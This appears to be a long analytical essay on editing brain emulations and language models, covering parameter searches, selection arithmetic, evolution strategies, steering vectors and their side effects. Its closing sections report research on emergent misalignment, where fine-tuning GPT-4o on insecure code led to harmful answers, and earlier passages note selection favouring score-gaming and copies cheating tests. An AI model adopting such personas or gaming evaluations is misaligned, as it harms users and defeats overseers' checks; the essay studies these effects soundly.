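Suppose an emulation has 30 adjustable parameters, and operators want to try five settings of each: normal, 10 or 20 per cent higher, and 10 or 20 per cent lower. That makes 5<sup>30</sup> combinations, or about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A million copies, each testing one combination a second, would need about 30 million years to try them all.

But the operators could test every pair of parameters. The 435 pairs, with 25 combinations of settings each, make 10,875 tests. Only 7,081 of these are different, because tests that change one parameter or none are repeated across pairs. At an hour of subjective time each, all 10,875 tests would cost roughly $90 million to $440 million at the early prices given before.

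If the parameters mostly interacted two at a time, the operators could use the tests of pairs to predict the score of any combination. They would start with the unedited copy's score, add the effect of each single change, and add a correction for each pair that worked better or worse together than expected. A computer could search these predictions, and the operators would only need to test the few most promising combinations.

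Predicting the effect of a combination by adding up pairs assumes that the effects are fairly smooth, but a crash is abrupt. Hampton's circuits showed almost no interaction between acid and warmth until they were close to failing, so tests at moderate doses could easily find nothing wrong. The combination predicted to work best would also tend to change many parameters at once, and data on pairs are least informative about such combinations.

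Random variation can also hide an edit's effect or make a useless edit look helpful. An operator needs about 400 trials with an edit and 400 without it to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If operators accepted any result that would occur by luck only one time in 20, about 270 of 10,875 edits with no effect would appear to help, and about as many would appear to do harm. Operators would have to retest the apparent improvements on fresh copies, as Shulman suggested.

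Emulation owners could test drug-like changes much faster than clinicians, because they could run copies side by side, while a clinician has one patient and perhaps a year. Judging by the arithmetic, tuning a few dozen parameters seems manageable. Deciding what the tests should measure and for how long is harder, since some effects of an edit wouldn't appear within the hour.

### Fast signals and slow learning

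A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Its synapses become temporarily less or more responsive over a fraction of a second to a few seconds, strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and appear or disappear over days to weeks. The sceptical 2026 essay that estimated the cost of an early emulation relies on this ordering of timescales when it calls fast signalling robust and learning rules sensitive.

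The crab's rhythm survives large changes to the speed of every channel, which fits the claim about fast signalling. The claim about learning rules rests on evidence from drugs, genes and sleep. Antidepressants such as Prozac alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair memory formation. A single change in the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. A lack of sleep badly disrupts the process that makes memories permanent. Based on this evidence, the essay compares slightly wrong learning rules to years on a drug. It adds that wrong rules could also push the emulation into states that no living brain can reach.

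The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is less clear than it looks. Benzodiazepines strengthen the effect of GABA at receptors that act within milliseconds, and they also disrupt memory. A change to fast signalling can therefore leave a person able to hold a conversation but impair what they learn from it. Some slow effects are also small. The COMT gene's influence is so slight that most people never notice which version they have.

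The stronger reason to worry about learning rules is that their errors can accumulate. Suppose an edit to a learning rule strengthens one class of synapse by an extra 0.1 per cent each day. Nobody would detect this in a day, but after a year those synapses would be 44 per cent too strong if nothing corrected them. If an edit to fast signalling made them 0.1 per cent too strong, the error would stay at 0.1 per cent.

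Living brains do make corrections, as the crabs show. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, found that after crabs spent three to four weeks in warm tanks, their rhythm crashed only at higher temperatures. The same thing happened in wild crabs after the winter of 2011–12, when the sea was 6–8°C warmer than usual. Circuits from four of those crabs kept their rhythm up to about 36°C, higher than the researchers had ever seen.

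With this kind of slow adjustment, a copy might get used to an edit that bothered it at first, or might gradually cancel out an edit that had worked well, much as people develop tolerance to a drug. The effects of an edit after a month could therefore differ from its effects after an hour. An emulation that left out the slow chemistry would not adjust in either way, so tests on it would be misleading about emulations that included it.

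Operators could avoid much of this by switching learning off and using the copy for something short. Such a frozen emulation can process information but can't form new memories, and according to the 2026 essay, it would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. The copy would need learning rules that were at least roughly right for an hour's work, and very good ones for a career.

### Which traits are within reach

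Mood, arousal and effort seem possible to change in an emulated brain, because people already change them with crude methods. Modafinil keeps people awake, and stimulants made the knapsack players persist. Brain stimulation can raise mood, sometimes too far. *Rewiring reward in addiction* (July 2026), a review of stimulation for drug dependence, lists several patients who developed hypomania, an abnormally energetic and elated state, which their doctors corrected by adjusting the stimulation settings.

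The evidence on depression is more mixed. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports that depression scores improved by about 47 per cent on average across the studies it covers. But randomised trials haven't shown a consistent benefit, according to *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area* (May 2026). Relieving severe depression is also different from making a contented person happier. An operator should expect to be able to make a copy calmer, keener or more wakeful, with side effects that vary from person to person, but should be much less confident of making it permanently cheerful.

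Drug-like changes seem unable to add a specific belief. Suppose an employer wants a copy to believe that the company always keeps its promises. If memories depend mainly on the relative strengths of synapses, that belief would be a pattern among the same classes of synapses that hold the copy's belief that Paris is in France. A global change multiplies the strength of every synapse in a class by the same number, so the pattern within each class stays the same. It might make all the copy's beliefs easier or harder to recall, but it can't add a new one.

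Choosing one of the 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of dial settings takes about 70 bits of information, as much as nine characters of plain text. That could pick out a mood or a level of energy, but not a set of opinions. An emulation's file, by comparison, would contain at least 9 trillion numbers.

Operators could still influence beliefs indirectly. A copy in a very good mood might become more trusting, and it would keep what it learned in that mood even after the mood passed. But it would trust everybody a little more, including people its employer would rather it distrusted.

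A global change also can't add a new ability by itself. A person who can't read Japanese still won't be able to after taking methylphenidate. But a global change might help a copy learn faster, and the 0.43 gain in recall is a small sign that this is possible. Operators could apply the change while the copy practised a skill, then reverse it so that nothing overwrote the skill. This would probably be the most valuable use of a global change, but it depends on the emulation's learning rules, which its makers are least likely to have got right.

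## How much selection and blind search could add

Operators who can't predict what an edit will do can still edit a thousand copies in different ways, test them and keep the best one. Livestock and crop breeders have long had a formula for the gain from this kind of selection, and a version of it applies to emulations.

### The gain from one round

Suppose a company wants better reasoning and makes 1,000 variants of one emulation, each with a different random edit. Some edits will improve reasoning, but a random change to a working brain will probably do damage more often than good. Let *s* be the spread of the edits' effects, in standard deviations of human reasoning ability, and let *m* be the average harm.

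If the effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the best of *N* variants lies on average *i* × *s* above the average variant, where *i* depends only on *N*. The value of *i* is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly because each further step up a bell curve is much rarer than the last.

The company can't see reasoning directly, though, and has to rely on test scores, which also depend on luck. The top scorer is usually both good and lucky. If scores correlate with the real trait at *r*, the winner's real lead is on average only *r* times as large as its lead in the scores. This gives:

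gain per round = *i* × *r* × *s* − *m*

A fairly good test might have *r* = 0.7. A reasonable guess for the spread is *s* = 0.2, since that is about the average effect of a dose of methylphenidate on healthy people. With 1,000 variants and no average harm, the gain is 3.24 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.45 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 67th percentile. If the average harm is 0.5 standard deviations, the best variant will probably be slightly worse than the original, so the company should keep the original.

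| Variants tested | Gain if *m* = 0 | Gain if *m* = 0.2 | Gain if *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Testing a million variants instead of a thousand adds only 0.23 standard deviations, so a company would usually do better to find gentler edits or improve its test. If the test's errors are purely random, making it four times as long raises *r* from 0.7 to about 0.89. The company could then test only 250 variants in the same computing time, but the gain would still rise from 0.45 to about 0.50 standard deviations.

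The formula probably overestimates how good the best variant would be, because it assumes a bell curve. An edit can ruin a mind completely but is unlikely to improve it by a similar amount, so severe failures would account for much of the spread.

Selection works much better on people than on edits, because people already differ by a full standard deviation and nobody has to be damaged to produce the difference. A company that tested 1,000 applicants, using a test with the same *r*, and scanned the best one would start 2.27 standard deviations above average. Edits with a spread of 0.2 would need five rounds to match that, even if they did no harm on average and each round gained as much as the first. The company can only do this once, since the next thousand applicants are unlikely to include anyone much better, so further gains would have to come from editing.

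### Why repeated rounds need not add up

Ten rounds that each gained 0.45 standard deviations would add up to 4.5, enough to take an average person beyond nearly everyone who has ever lived. But the formula gives the gain from only one round, and *s* and *m* can change after each round. A copy that has already had its best dose of a drug has nothing more to gain from that drug, and the crab experiments showed that a circuit with one harmless change can fail sooner under the next. If each round gained four-fifths as much as the one before, even endless rounds would add only about 2.3 standard deviations. If each round also did a fixed amount of harm, the search would stop sooner.

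The statistician Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why gains tend to shrink. His geometric model represents an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each independent trait. The organism is a distance *d* from the ideal point, where every trait has its best value. A random change moves the organism a distance *z* in a random direction, and the change helps if the organism ends up closer to the ideal.

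Most of a random step goes sideways. By Pythagoras's theorem, the step helps only if the cosine of the angle between it and the direction of the ideal is more than *z*/2*d*. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine for a random direction follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. The chance that a random change helps is therefore

1 − Φ(*z*√*n* / 2*d*)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With *z* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, the chance is 31 per cent if there are 100 traits. With 10,000 traits it is about 3 in 10 million, so a company that tested a thousand variants would almost certainly find nothing.

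Smaller changes help more often, but each success achieves much less. With 10,000 traits, a step of 0.01 helps 31 per cent of the time. Operators who had a perfect test, always used the best step size and copied the best of 1,000 variants each round would need about 13 rounds to halve the distance to the ideal with 100 traits, and about 1,300 rounds with 10,000. The best step size shrinks with the remaining distance, so later rounds gain less than earlier ones.

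The chance that a blind edit helps depends on the distance from the ideal, *d*, as well as the number of traits. If *d* is 5 instead of 1, a step of 0.1 helps 16 per cent of the time even with 10,000 traits. According to Algernon's law, people should already be close to the ideal for abilities that evolution favoured, such as remembering where food is. They may be far from an employer's ideal in other traits, such as being content to check invoices for 70 hours a week. Fisher's model therefore supports the earlier conclusion that blind edits should work better on motives than on general ability.

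Copying only the best variant also wastes most of the information from the tests. Operators could instead add up all 1,000 edits, weighting each by its score, with negative weights for harmful edits. The useful parts of the edits would reinforce each other, while the sideways parts would largely cancel out because they point in different directions. In Fisher's model with 10,000 traits, this would halve the distance in about 15 rounds instead of 1,300. The method, which computer scientists call an evolution strategy, requires edits that can be added together, such as small numerical changes to synapses, and whose effects add up in roughly the same way.

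### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Fisher assumed that only one combination of settings is ideal. If many combinations work equally well, a random change is less likely to be fatal.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this on a simulated version of the lobster's stomach circuit, simplified to three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. They also used 16 model neurons, five or six for each position in the circuit. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

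About 4 million circuits, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order. The team then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures of timing, such as the length of each burst. About 450,000 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, were within the normal range on all 15. Every combination of neurons could produce a normal rhythm with some set of synapses. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range, and the seventh nearly always had to be weak.

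So a random choice of settings produced a normal lobster rhythm about once in 45 tries, far more often than Fisher's model with thousands of traits would suggest. But the team had chosen model neurons that already behaved realistically on their own, so part of the problem was solved before the search began. A brain also needs many circuits to work at once. If ten circuits each had an independent 2.2 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be about 3 in 10<sup>17</sup>.

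Nowotny and Rabinovich's *Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether real animals vary as much as these models and whether a database of simulations can answer that. This is less of a problem for emulation, because operators would be editing a model and would need to know which changes it tolerates, whether or not real lobsters vary as much.

Operators would start from a brain that already works, so a later study from Marder's laboratory is closer to their situation. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, began with 100 working versions of a similar three-neuron circuit. Each had 34 settings, of which 7 were the strengths of synapses and 27 were the strengths of electrical currents within the neurons. They changed either all the synapses or all the internal currents at random, by up to a chosen percentage,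 and checked whether the rhythm survived. They did this 1,000 times for each size of change in each circuit.

The share of circuits that survived fell steadily as the changes grew, and some of the 100 were much more robust than others. All of them tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their internal currents, so operators would probably do less damage by altering how strongly neurons connect than by altering how each neuron fires. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which also examines the crab's circuit, reports that neural systems can withstand some changes to their settings and still be highly sensitive to others.

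These experiments measure how often a random change does no obvious harm, not how often it improves a circuit, because a circuit passes if its rhythm is normal. But Fournier and colleagues found their 100 circuits with a genetic algorithm, a form of blind search that keeps and recombines the best scorers. It worked because the team could define a good rhythm exactly and score it automatically, which is much harder to do for a good employee.

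### Random changes to language models

The best evidence about improvement comes from artificial networks, because researchers have tried blind search on language models with billions of weights (adjustable numbers). Until recently, most researchers expected it to fail, for roughly the reason Fisher's model suggests.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the averaging method described above. In each round they made 30 variants of a model by adding a small random number to every weight. They tested the variants, combined the random changes according to the scores, and added the result to the model. One of their tasks was a number puzzle called Countdown. A typical problem is to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, and one answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

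The search raised accuracy on Countdown by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models. Reinforcement learning, the standard method, which rewards a model for good answers, raised it by 18 to 21 points. The search took one model with 3 billion weights from 10 to 60.5 per cent. It usually needed less than a fifth as many test questions to match reinforcement learning, even though the team had tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model and used the same settings for every search.

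This would be impossible if every weight were a separate trait in Fisher's sense. With 7 billion traits, a thousand rounds of 30 variants would cover less than a hundred-thousandth of the squared distance to the ideal. So the number of directions that matter for a task must be far smaller than the number of weights, and Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. If a brain is like this too, counting its synapses would make blind search look much harder than it is.

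A single round of selection can also help. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made up to 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a set of practice questions, and had them vote on the answer to each new question. This mostly matched or beat standard training on tasks in mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing. Helpful variants were more common near larger models and practically absent near untrained ones.

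Most of the helpful variants were specialists. When Gan and Isola tested 500 variants on seven tasks, those that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others. The gains also levelled off as the team tried more variants, as the formula predicts for a single round, because *i* grows slowly.

Later work has weakened the case that the single-round results came from finding better minds. Gan and Isola themselves examined one model's gains on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. They found that 19 percentage points came from correcting the format of answers that were already right, and about 12 came from solving problems that the original model got wrong.

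Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then matched most of the gains without changing the model. They gave each "variant" a fixed random preference for some words over others, selected the best 50 as before, and let them vote. On 500 harder mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63 to 81 per cent, while random changes to the weights raised it to 75 per cent. Asking the unaltered model many times, with some randomness in its answers, and taking the most common answer gave 78 per cent.

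The team also averaged the weights of the winning variants into one model, which scored between 1.5 points below and 3.3 points above the original on seven tasks. The gains from individually helpful edits can therefore fail to accumulate when the edits are combined. Qiu's search succeeded by taking many small steps and testing a new set of variants after each.

For an employer who wants one improved emulation to copy, the performance of the single best variant matters most. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) selected the best of 1,000 random variants of a model with 1.5 billion weights. That variant scored 66.1 per cent on GSM8K, up from the original model's 61.5, but 39.8 per cent on harder problems, down from 41.0. When the best 20 variants voted, accuracy reached 72.4 per cent on GSM8K and 53.6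 per cent on the harder problems.

They also tried Bayesian optimisation, the method that researchers used to tune brain stimulation in rats. It usually did as well with 200 variants as random search did with 1,000. It once found a variant that raised a model's Countdown score from 15.5 to 34.5 per cent, but the team could not find it again in later runs.

Owners of an emulation could also use voting, putting the same question to 50 copies in slightly different states of mind and taking the most common answer, without editing any of them. This would take 50 times as much computing as asking one copy, and it only works for questions whose answers can be compared, so it could help with a diagnosis but not with writing a novel.

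### Would a brain respond in the same way?

An adult brain resembles a large trained model in having had broad training, which Gan and Isola consider the most important factor. They demonstrated this with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, random changes to it produced many different predictions, some better than the original's. Without training, random changes did almost nothing. When they trained it only on straight lines and tested it on one, it was already nearly perfect, and random changes could not improve it.

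People learn from an enormous variety of experience, so there may well be useful variants near a human brain. But the people employers most want to copy may be like the network trained on straight lines. A tax lawyer with 20 years of practice probably has little hidden ability in tax law for a random change to release, and probably has no trouble with the format of answers for such a change to fix.

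Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue that random search works by releasing abilities that a model already has. For most tasks, they could reproduce the effect of further training by adding one push to each layer of the network, the same for every question. A random change to the weights helps if it pushes in a direction that works, which is more likely when there are more such directions.

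A test of the idea used 300 random variants at each of several sizes of change, keeping the best 20 each time. On average, about a fifth of the chosen variants still helped on new GSM8K questions, and 6 of the 18 models had no helpful variants. Further tests covered nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language. The search found nothing in any model for the three behaviours that tolerated the least variation in the push.

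If this holds for brains, blind search could bring out the best of what a person can already do, such as the concentration they manage on a good day. It probably wouldn't give them a skill they had never learned. Shulman's restarts from a worker's best moment would do much the same without any editing.

The language model results weaken Algernon's law as an argument against editing, because random changes to a language model alter what it has learned. The equivalent in an emulation would be to adjust the strengths of individual synapses. These strengths depend largely on one person's experience, and evolution has never had a chance to tune them for that person's job. Operators who change synapses at random may therefore find more improvements than operators who change a whole class of receptors, and Fournier's circuits suggest they would also do less damage.

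Unlike a language model, whose weights stay fixed while it answers test questions, an emulated brain keeps learning during the test, so the effect of a small random change could fade or grow within days. Nobody knows, either, whether a brain has as few useful directions as a language model. Researchers could find out by making random changes to an emulated mouse that had learned a task, long before anyone had a human emulation.

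### What a search would cost

The 2026 estimate for an early emulation is $20,000 to $80,000 per hour of clock time, with a central figure of $40,000. At five times human speed, the emulation would experience 40 hours, roughly a working week, in eight hours. Testing one variant for that long would cost $160,000 to $640,000, and testing 1,000 would cost $160 million to $640 million. At human speed, the cost would be five times as high.

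By comparison, Gan and Isola searched through 2,000 variants of a language model in 3.2 minutes on 200 processors, which would cost about $20 at the hourly rate of $2 per processor assumed in the emulation estimate. Language model researchers can therefore afford more wasteful searches than the owners of an early emulation could.

A search like Qiu's would cost about as much as the single round of 1,000 variants. If it took 1,000 rounds of 30 variants, with an hour-long test of each variant, the 30,000 subjective hours would cost $120 million to $480 million. The search would take about eight days, because each round has to finish before the next can start. An hour might also be too short to detect the small differences between variants that the method depends on.

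Operators could save most of the money by testing in stages. They might give all 1,000 variants one hour, the best 100 another ten hours, and the best ten a full 40-hour week. That takes 2,400 subjective hours instead of 40,000 and costs about $10 million to $38 million. The first test could eliminate a variant that starts slowly but would have won.

Cheaper computing would help too. The largest expense is the memory needed to store the state of every synapse. Leaving out the weakest 50–90% of synapses might reduce that memory by a factor of two to ten, but nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and the omission would itself be a crude edit to the whole brain.

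The time needed to recoup the search doesn't depend on the price of computing, because the search and the winning copy run on the same hardware. The full search of 1,000 variants uses 8,000 clock hours of emulation. If it produced a worker who did 5 per cent more per hour, the extra output would make up for those hours after 160,000 hours of work, which 100 copies would complete in 67 days. A company with thousands of emulations would therefore have a strong reason to search, but a company with only one or two would have none.

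### When the score rises and the copy gets worse

The formula treats *r* as fixed, but *r* falls when operators select very hard on one test. Cendra and colleagues ranked 200 variants by their scores on 200 practice questions. Up to a practice score of about 80 per cent, variants with higher scores also did better on new questions. Above that, practice scores rose to 88 per cent while accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68 per cent, so the top variants differed mainly in their luck with the practice questions.

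Using 1,000 practice questions instead of 200 raised the final result by about 2.5 points. Operators would similarly need new tests for every round and a final test that no earlier round had used.

Selection favours whatever raises the score, so it can also favour variants that do something the testers didn't want, even when the models aren't trying to deceive anyone. In Dufour's experiments, the method with random word preferences improved accuracy on a task of classifying chemical reactions, partly by choosing the most common class more often. Its overall accuracy was 42.7 per cent, against 39.4 per cent for random changes to the weights, but when each class counted equally, its accuracy was lower, at 26.7 per cent against 29.7.

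Averaging across variants may give some protection against cheating. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, rewarding only brevity. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, even though its score didn't penalise nonsense. The team thinks this is because the strategy favours regions where most variants do well, and a trick that needs very precise settings stops working when those settings are randomly changed. Operators who copied only the best variant would lose this protection. An emulated person could also cheat deliberately if they realised that a test would decide which copies survived.

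Traits that nobody tests can also get worse. Suppose edits that improve concentration tend to reduce caution, with a correlation of −0.3 between the effects on the two traits and the same spread for both. Each round that raises concentration by 0.45 standard deviations then lowers caution by about 0.14, and ten rounds lower it by about 1.4. Selection wouldn't prevent this, because caution doesn't affect the score. Fine-tuned language models have also shown hidden side effects.

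Operators could look for such damage by testing copies under strain. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that researchers can tell apart circuits that look alike by injecting current into the cells. The equivalent for a person might be a night without sleep or a furious customer. A one-week test would still miss harm that takes months to develop. Longer tests of the best few copies would catch more of it, but after ten rounds any of the ten edits might have caused the harm, so operators would have to test each one.

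### The copies that fail

Testing 1,000 variants for a working week each would add up to about four and a half years of experience. The operators would keep one copy and discard the other 999, most of them impaired or mentally ill if Shulman is right.

Whether discarding the copies is wrong depends partly on what they want. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could continue her life and commitments. A volunteer like that could agree before the search began, but she would be agreeing as the unedited person, and a variant might withdraw consent after an hour of confusion or terror. An edit that changes someone's motives could also make them more or less willing to stop existing.

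Operators could store failed variants instead of deleting them. A full copy of one would take up several petabytes and might cost around $70,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices, though saving only its differences from the original would cost much less. Even that might be unnecessary, since Qiu's team kept only the seed number from which a computer could regenerate each variant's random changes. If an emulation ran exactly the same way each time, its operators could recreate a deleted copy from the saved state, the seed and a record of everything it had experienced. That might reassure someone who fears deletion, but running the copy again would repeat any suffering.

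No court has decided the legal status of an emulation. If judges treated every variant as a person, a search like this might amount to hundreds of killings, and companies would either abandon it or move it to a country with different rules. If they treated variants as software, the main legal question would be who owned the scan. Regulators might also treat the search as medical research. Ethics committees don't approve drug trials in which the researchers expect most participants to be impaired, so a company would probably have to show that its edits were mild before testing them.

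Mild edits and smaller searches would sacrifice less of the gain than companies might claim. By the formula, testing 100 variants instead of 1,000 keeps 77 per cent of the gain if the edits do no harm on average, and it spares 900 copies from testing. Testing in stages would reduce the copies' total experience to about 100 days, and operators could stop any test at the first sign of distress.

But a copy could score well and still feel bad. If the most productive state is an anxious one, as Bostrom thought possible, a search that measured only output would select for it. Most failed copies would exist for a few hours or days, whereas the company might run thousands of copies of the winner for years. Testers would therefore need to measure how the copies felt as well as how much they produced, and refuse to copy a miserable winner.

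## What editing neural networks shows

AI companies usually edit a language model by calculating which changes to its weights would help, and rarely by making random changes, though these can also improve it. The calculation works whether or not anyone understands what the weights do, so language models are the best existing test of how far people can change a mind-like system that they only partly understand. Companies mostly use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network on a small set of examples. Researchers also use steering vectors, which are patterns of activity that they add inside a network while it runs.

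### How fine-tuning works

A network with only two weights might have A = 0.5 and B = 0.2. It multiplies each weight by its own input and adds the results. If A's input is 2 and B's is 1, the output is 1.2. If the right answer is 2.2, the output is 1 too low. Trainers often square this difference to get the error, which here is also 1.

The trainers then calculate how fast the error would change if they changed each weight. Here it would fall at a rate of 4 per unit added to A and 2 per unit added to B, because A has the larger input. They move each weight by a small multiple of its rate. With a multiple of 0.05, A rises to 0.7 and B to 0.3. The output is now 1.7, and the error has fallen from 1 to 0.25. Another round would reduce it again.

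A language model has billions of weights in dozens of layers, and most of them affect the output only through later layers. Backpropagation calculates how quickly the error changes as each weight changes. It starts from the error and works backwards, using the rates in each layer to calculate those in the layer before. One backward pass covers every weight and takes only a few times as long as running the network once. A blind search gets just one score from each variant, so it usually needs many more runs to find a good direction for changing the weights.

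To fine-tune a language model, trainers supply prompts and the answers they want. The error measures how unlikely the model made each word of those answers, so a 200-word answer provides about 200 corrections. Trainers often leave the original weights unchanged and adjust a much smaller set of added numbers, which they can remove later. They don't need to know which weights hold which skill.

### How a steering vector works

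Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers to the next, and the list changes with every word. A model with 7 billion weights might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each list has only three numbers.

A researcher who wants a model to flatter people less collects pairs of answers to the same questions, one flattering and one frank, and records the model's activity in one layer. Suppose the average is (4, 1, 7) for the flattering answers and (2, 1, 8) for the frank ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (2, 0, −1). If the layer's activity is later (5, 3, 6), adding the vector changes it to (7, 3, 5) and pushes the model towards flattery, while subtracting it gives (3, 3, 7) and pushes the model towards frankness. The researcher repeats the subtraction at every word, and can double or halve the push,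 without changing the model's weights.

Averaging over many pairs helps cancel out differences unrelated to flattery. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used between 204 and 900 pairs for each behaviour.

In 2025 a team that included researchers from Anthropic automated the method for character traits and called the results persona vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) explains the procedure. Someone describes a trait in ordinary language. The model answers a set of questions, first with instructions to show the trait, then with instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases.

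### What steering changes and what it costs

Zeng and colleagues made vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and had another copy of gpt-oss score how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The models already scored highly on nine traits that concerned getting work done, such as resourcefulness and adaptability, and the strongest push added only 2 to 4 points on average. Nineteen general traits of personality and style rose by 21 points in Qwen and 11 in gpt-oss. Exaggeration was the easiest trait to increase in both models, and rudeness and making up facts were also among the easiest in Qwen.

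This fits the earlier expectation that an emulation's manner and motives would be easier to change than its abilities. But the scale exaggerates the contrast, because a trait that starts above 70 has little room to rise.

Steering can also be a poor way to make a small adjustment. Under the strongest push towards "evil", gpt-oss's answers averaged about 62 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 49, so most answers must have been near one end of the scale. The push mainly made evil answers more frequent, rather than making every answer somewhat evil. An employer who steered a copy to be a little keener might likewise get one that was sometimes fanatical.

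Combining vectors was difficult too. The team tried all 171 pairs of the general traits in Qwen, with both vectors at full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, only one stayed strong in 67, and both weakened in 40. In each of those 40 pairs, neither trait was strong in the model by default.

Raj measured how much ability models lost when steered. Raj steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights to increase or decrease each of seven behaviours, which makes 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept losses within a set limit on three tests of knowledge and common sense, then checked it on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the best choice in 32 cases was not to steer, and only 9 of the other 24 settings still worked within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings did. Across all the settings Raj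 chose, steering raised the chance of the desired answer in a two-way choice by about 12 percentage points, while random pushes of the same size had almost no effect.

Passing the three tests did not protect other abilities. At the 3-point limit, scores on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Steering also worked less predictably when the models wrote freely. Raj could increase or reduce flattery, but steering the models either towards or away from making things up produced slightly more made-up answers.

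Asking may work better than steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two models, testing fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects. No method that changed a model's activity outperformed a written instruction without also causing more damage. The equivalent for an emulation is to ask the person to behave differently, which takes almost no effort. Steering would be worth its side effects mainly when the person refused, couldn't comply, or might only pretend to.

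According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), side effects arise because training keeps a network's activity within a limited region, and stronger steering pushes it further outside that region, where later layers handle it badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the steering direction may be mixed up with unrelated features, and that the right strength may vary from case to case. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of this mixing. Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't aimed at, and the gain vanished or reversed when they steered the opposite way.

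### How insecure code changed everything else

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues named and, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), discovered by accident. In 2025 they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humans, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

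The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked to show interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational code had almost the same flaws as the code that caused the effect, so the harm seems to have come from what the code implied about whoever was writing it.

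Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a likely mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The team then trained a second network to split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, each a direction that they could use as a steering vector. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after harmful fine-tuning.

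Ten features controlled the misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona", was active mainly on text in which morally dubious characters spoke. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team concluded that the model had learned many characters from human writing. Strengthening a malicious character is an effective way to make bad answers more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

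Later experiments support this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered one model with a single feature and got misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features did almost nothing. However, only a fifth of the features the team had chosen by description worked, and how much fine-tuning had raised a feature did not predict whether it would work. The descriptions gave the team a useful shortlist, but they still had to test each feature.

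Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that a 14-billion-weight model already had, before any harmful training, a set of directions in its activity that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. But the treated model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf had not prevented the broader misalignment while preserving the trained behaviour.

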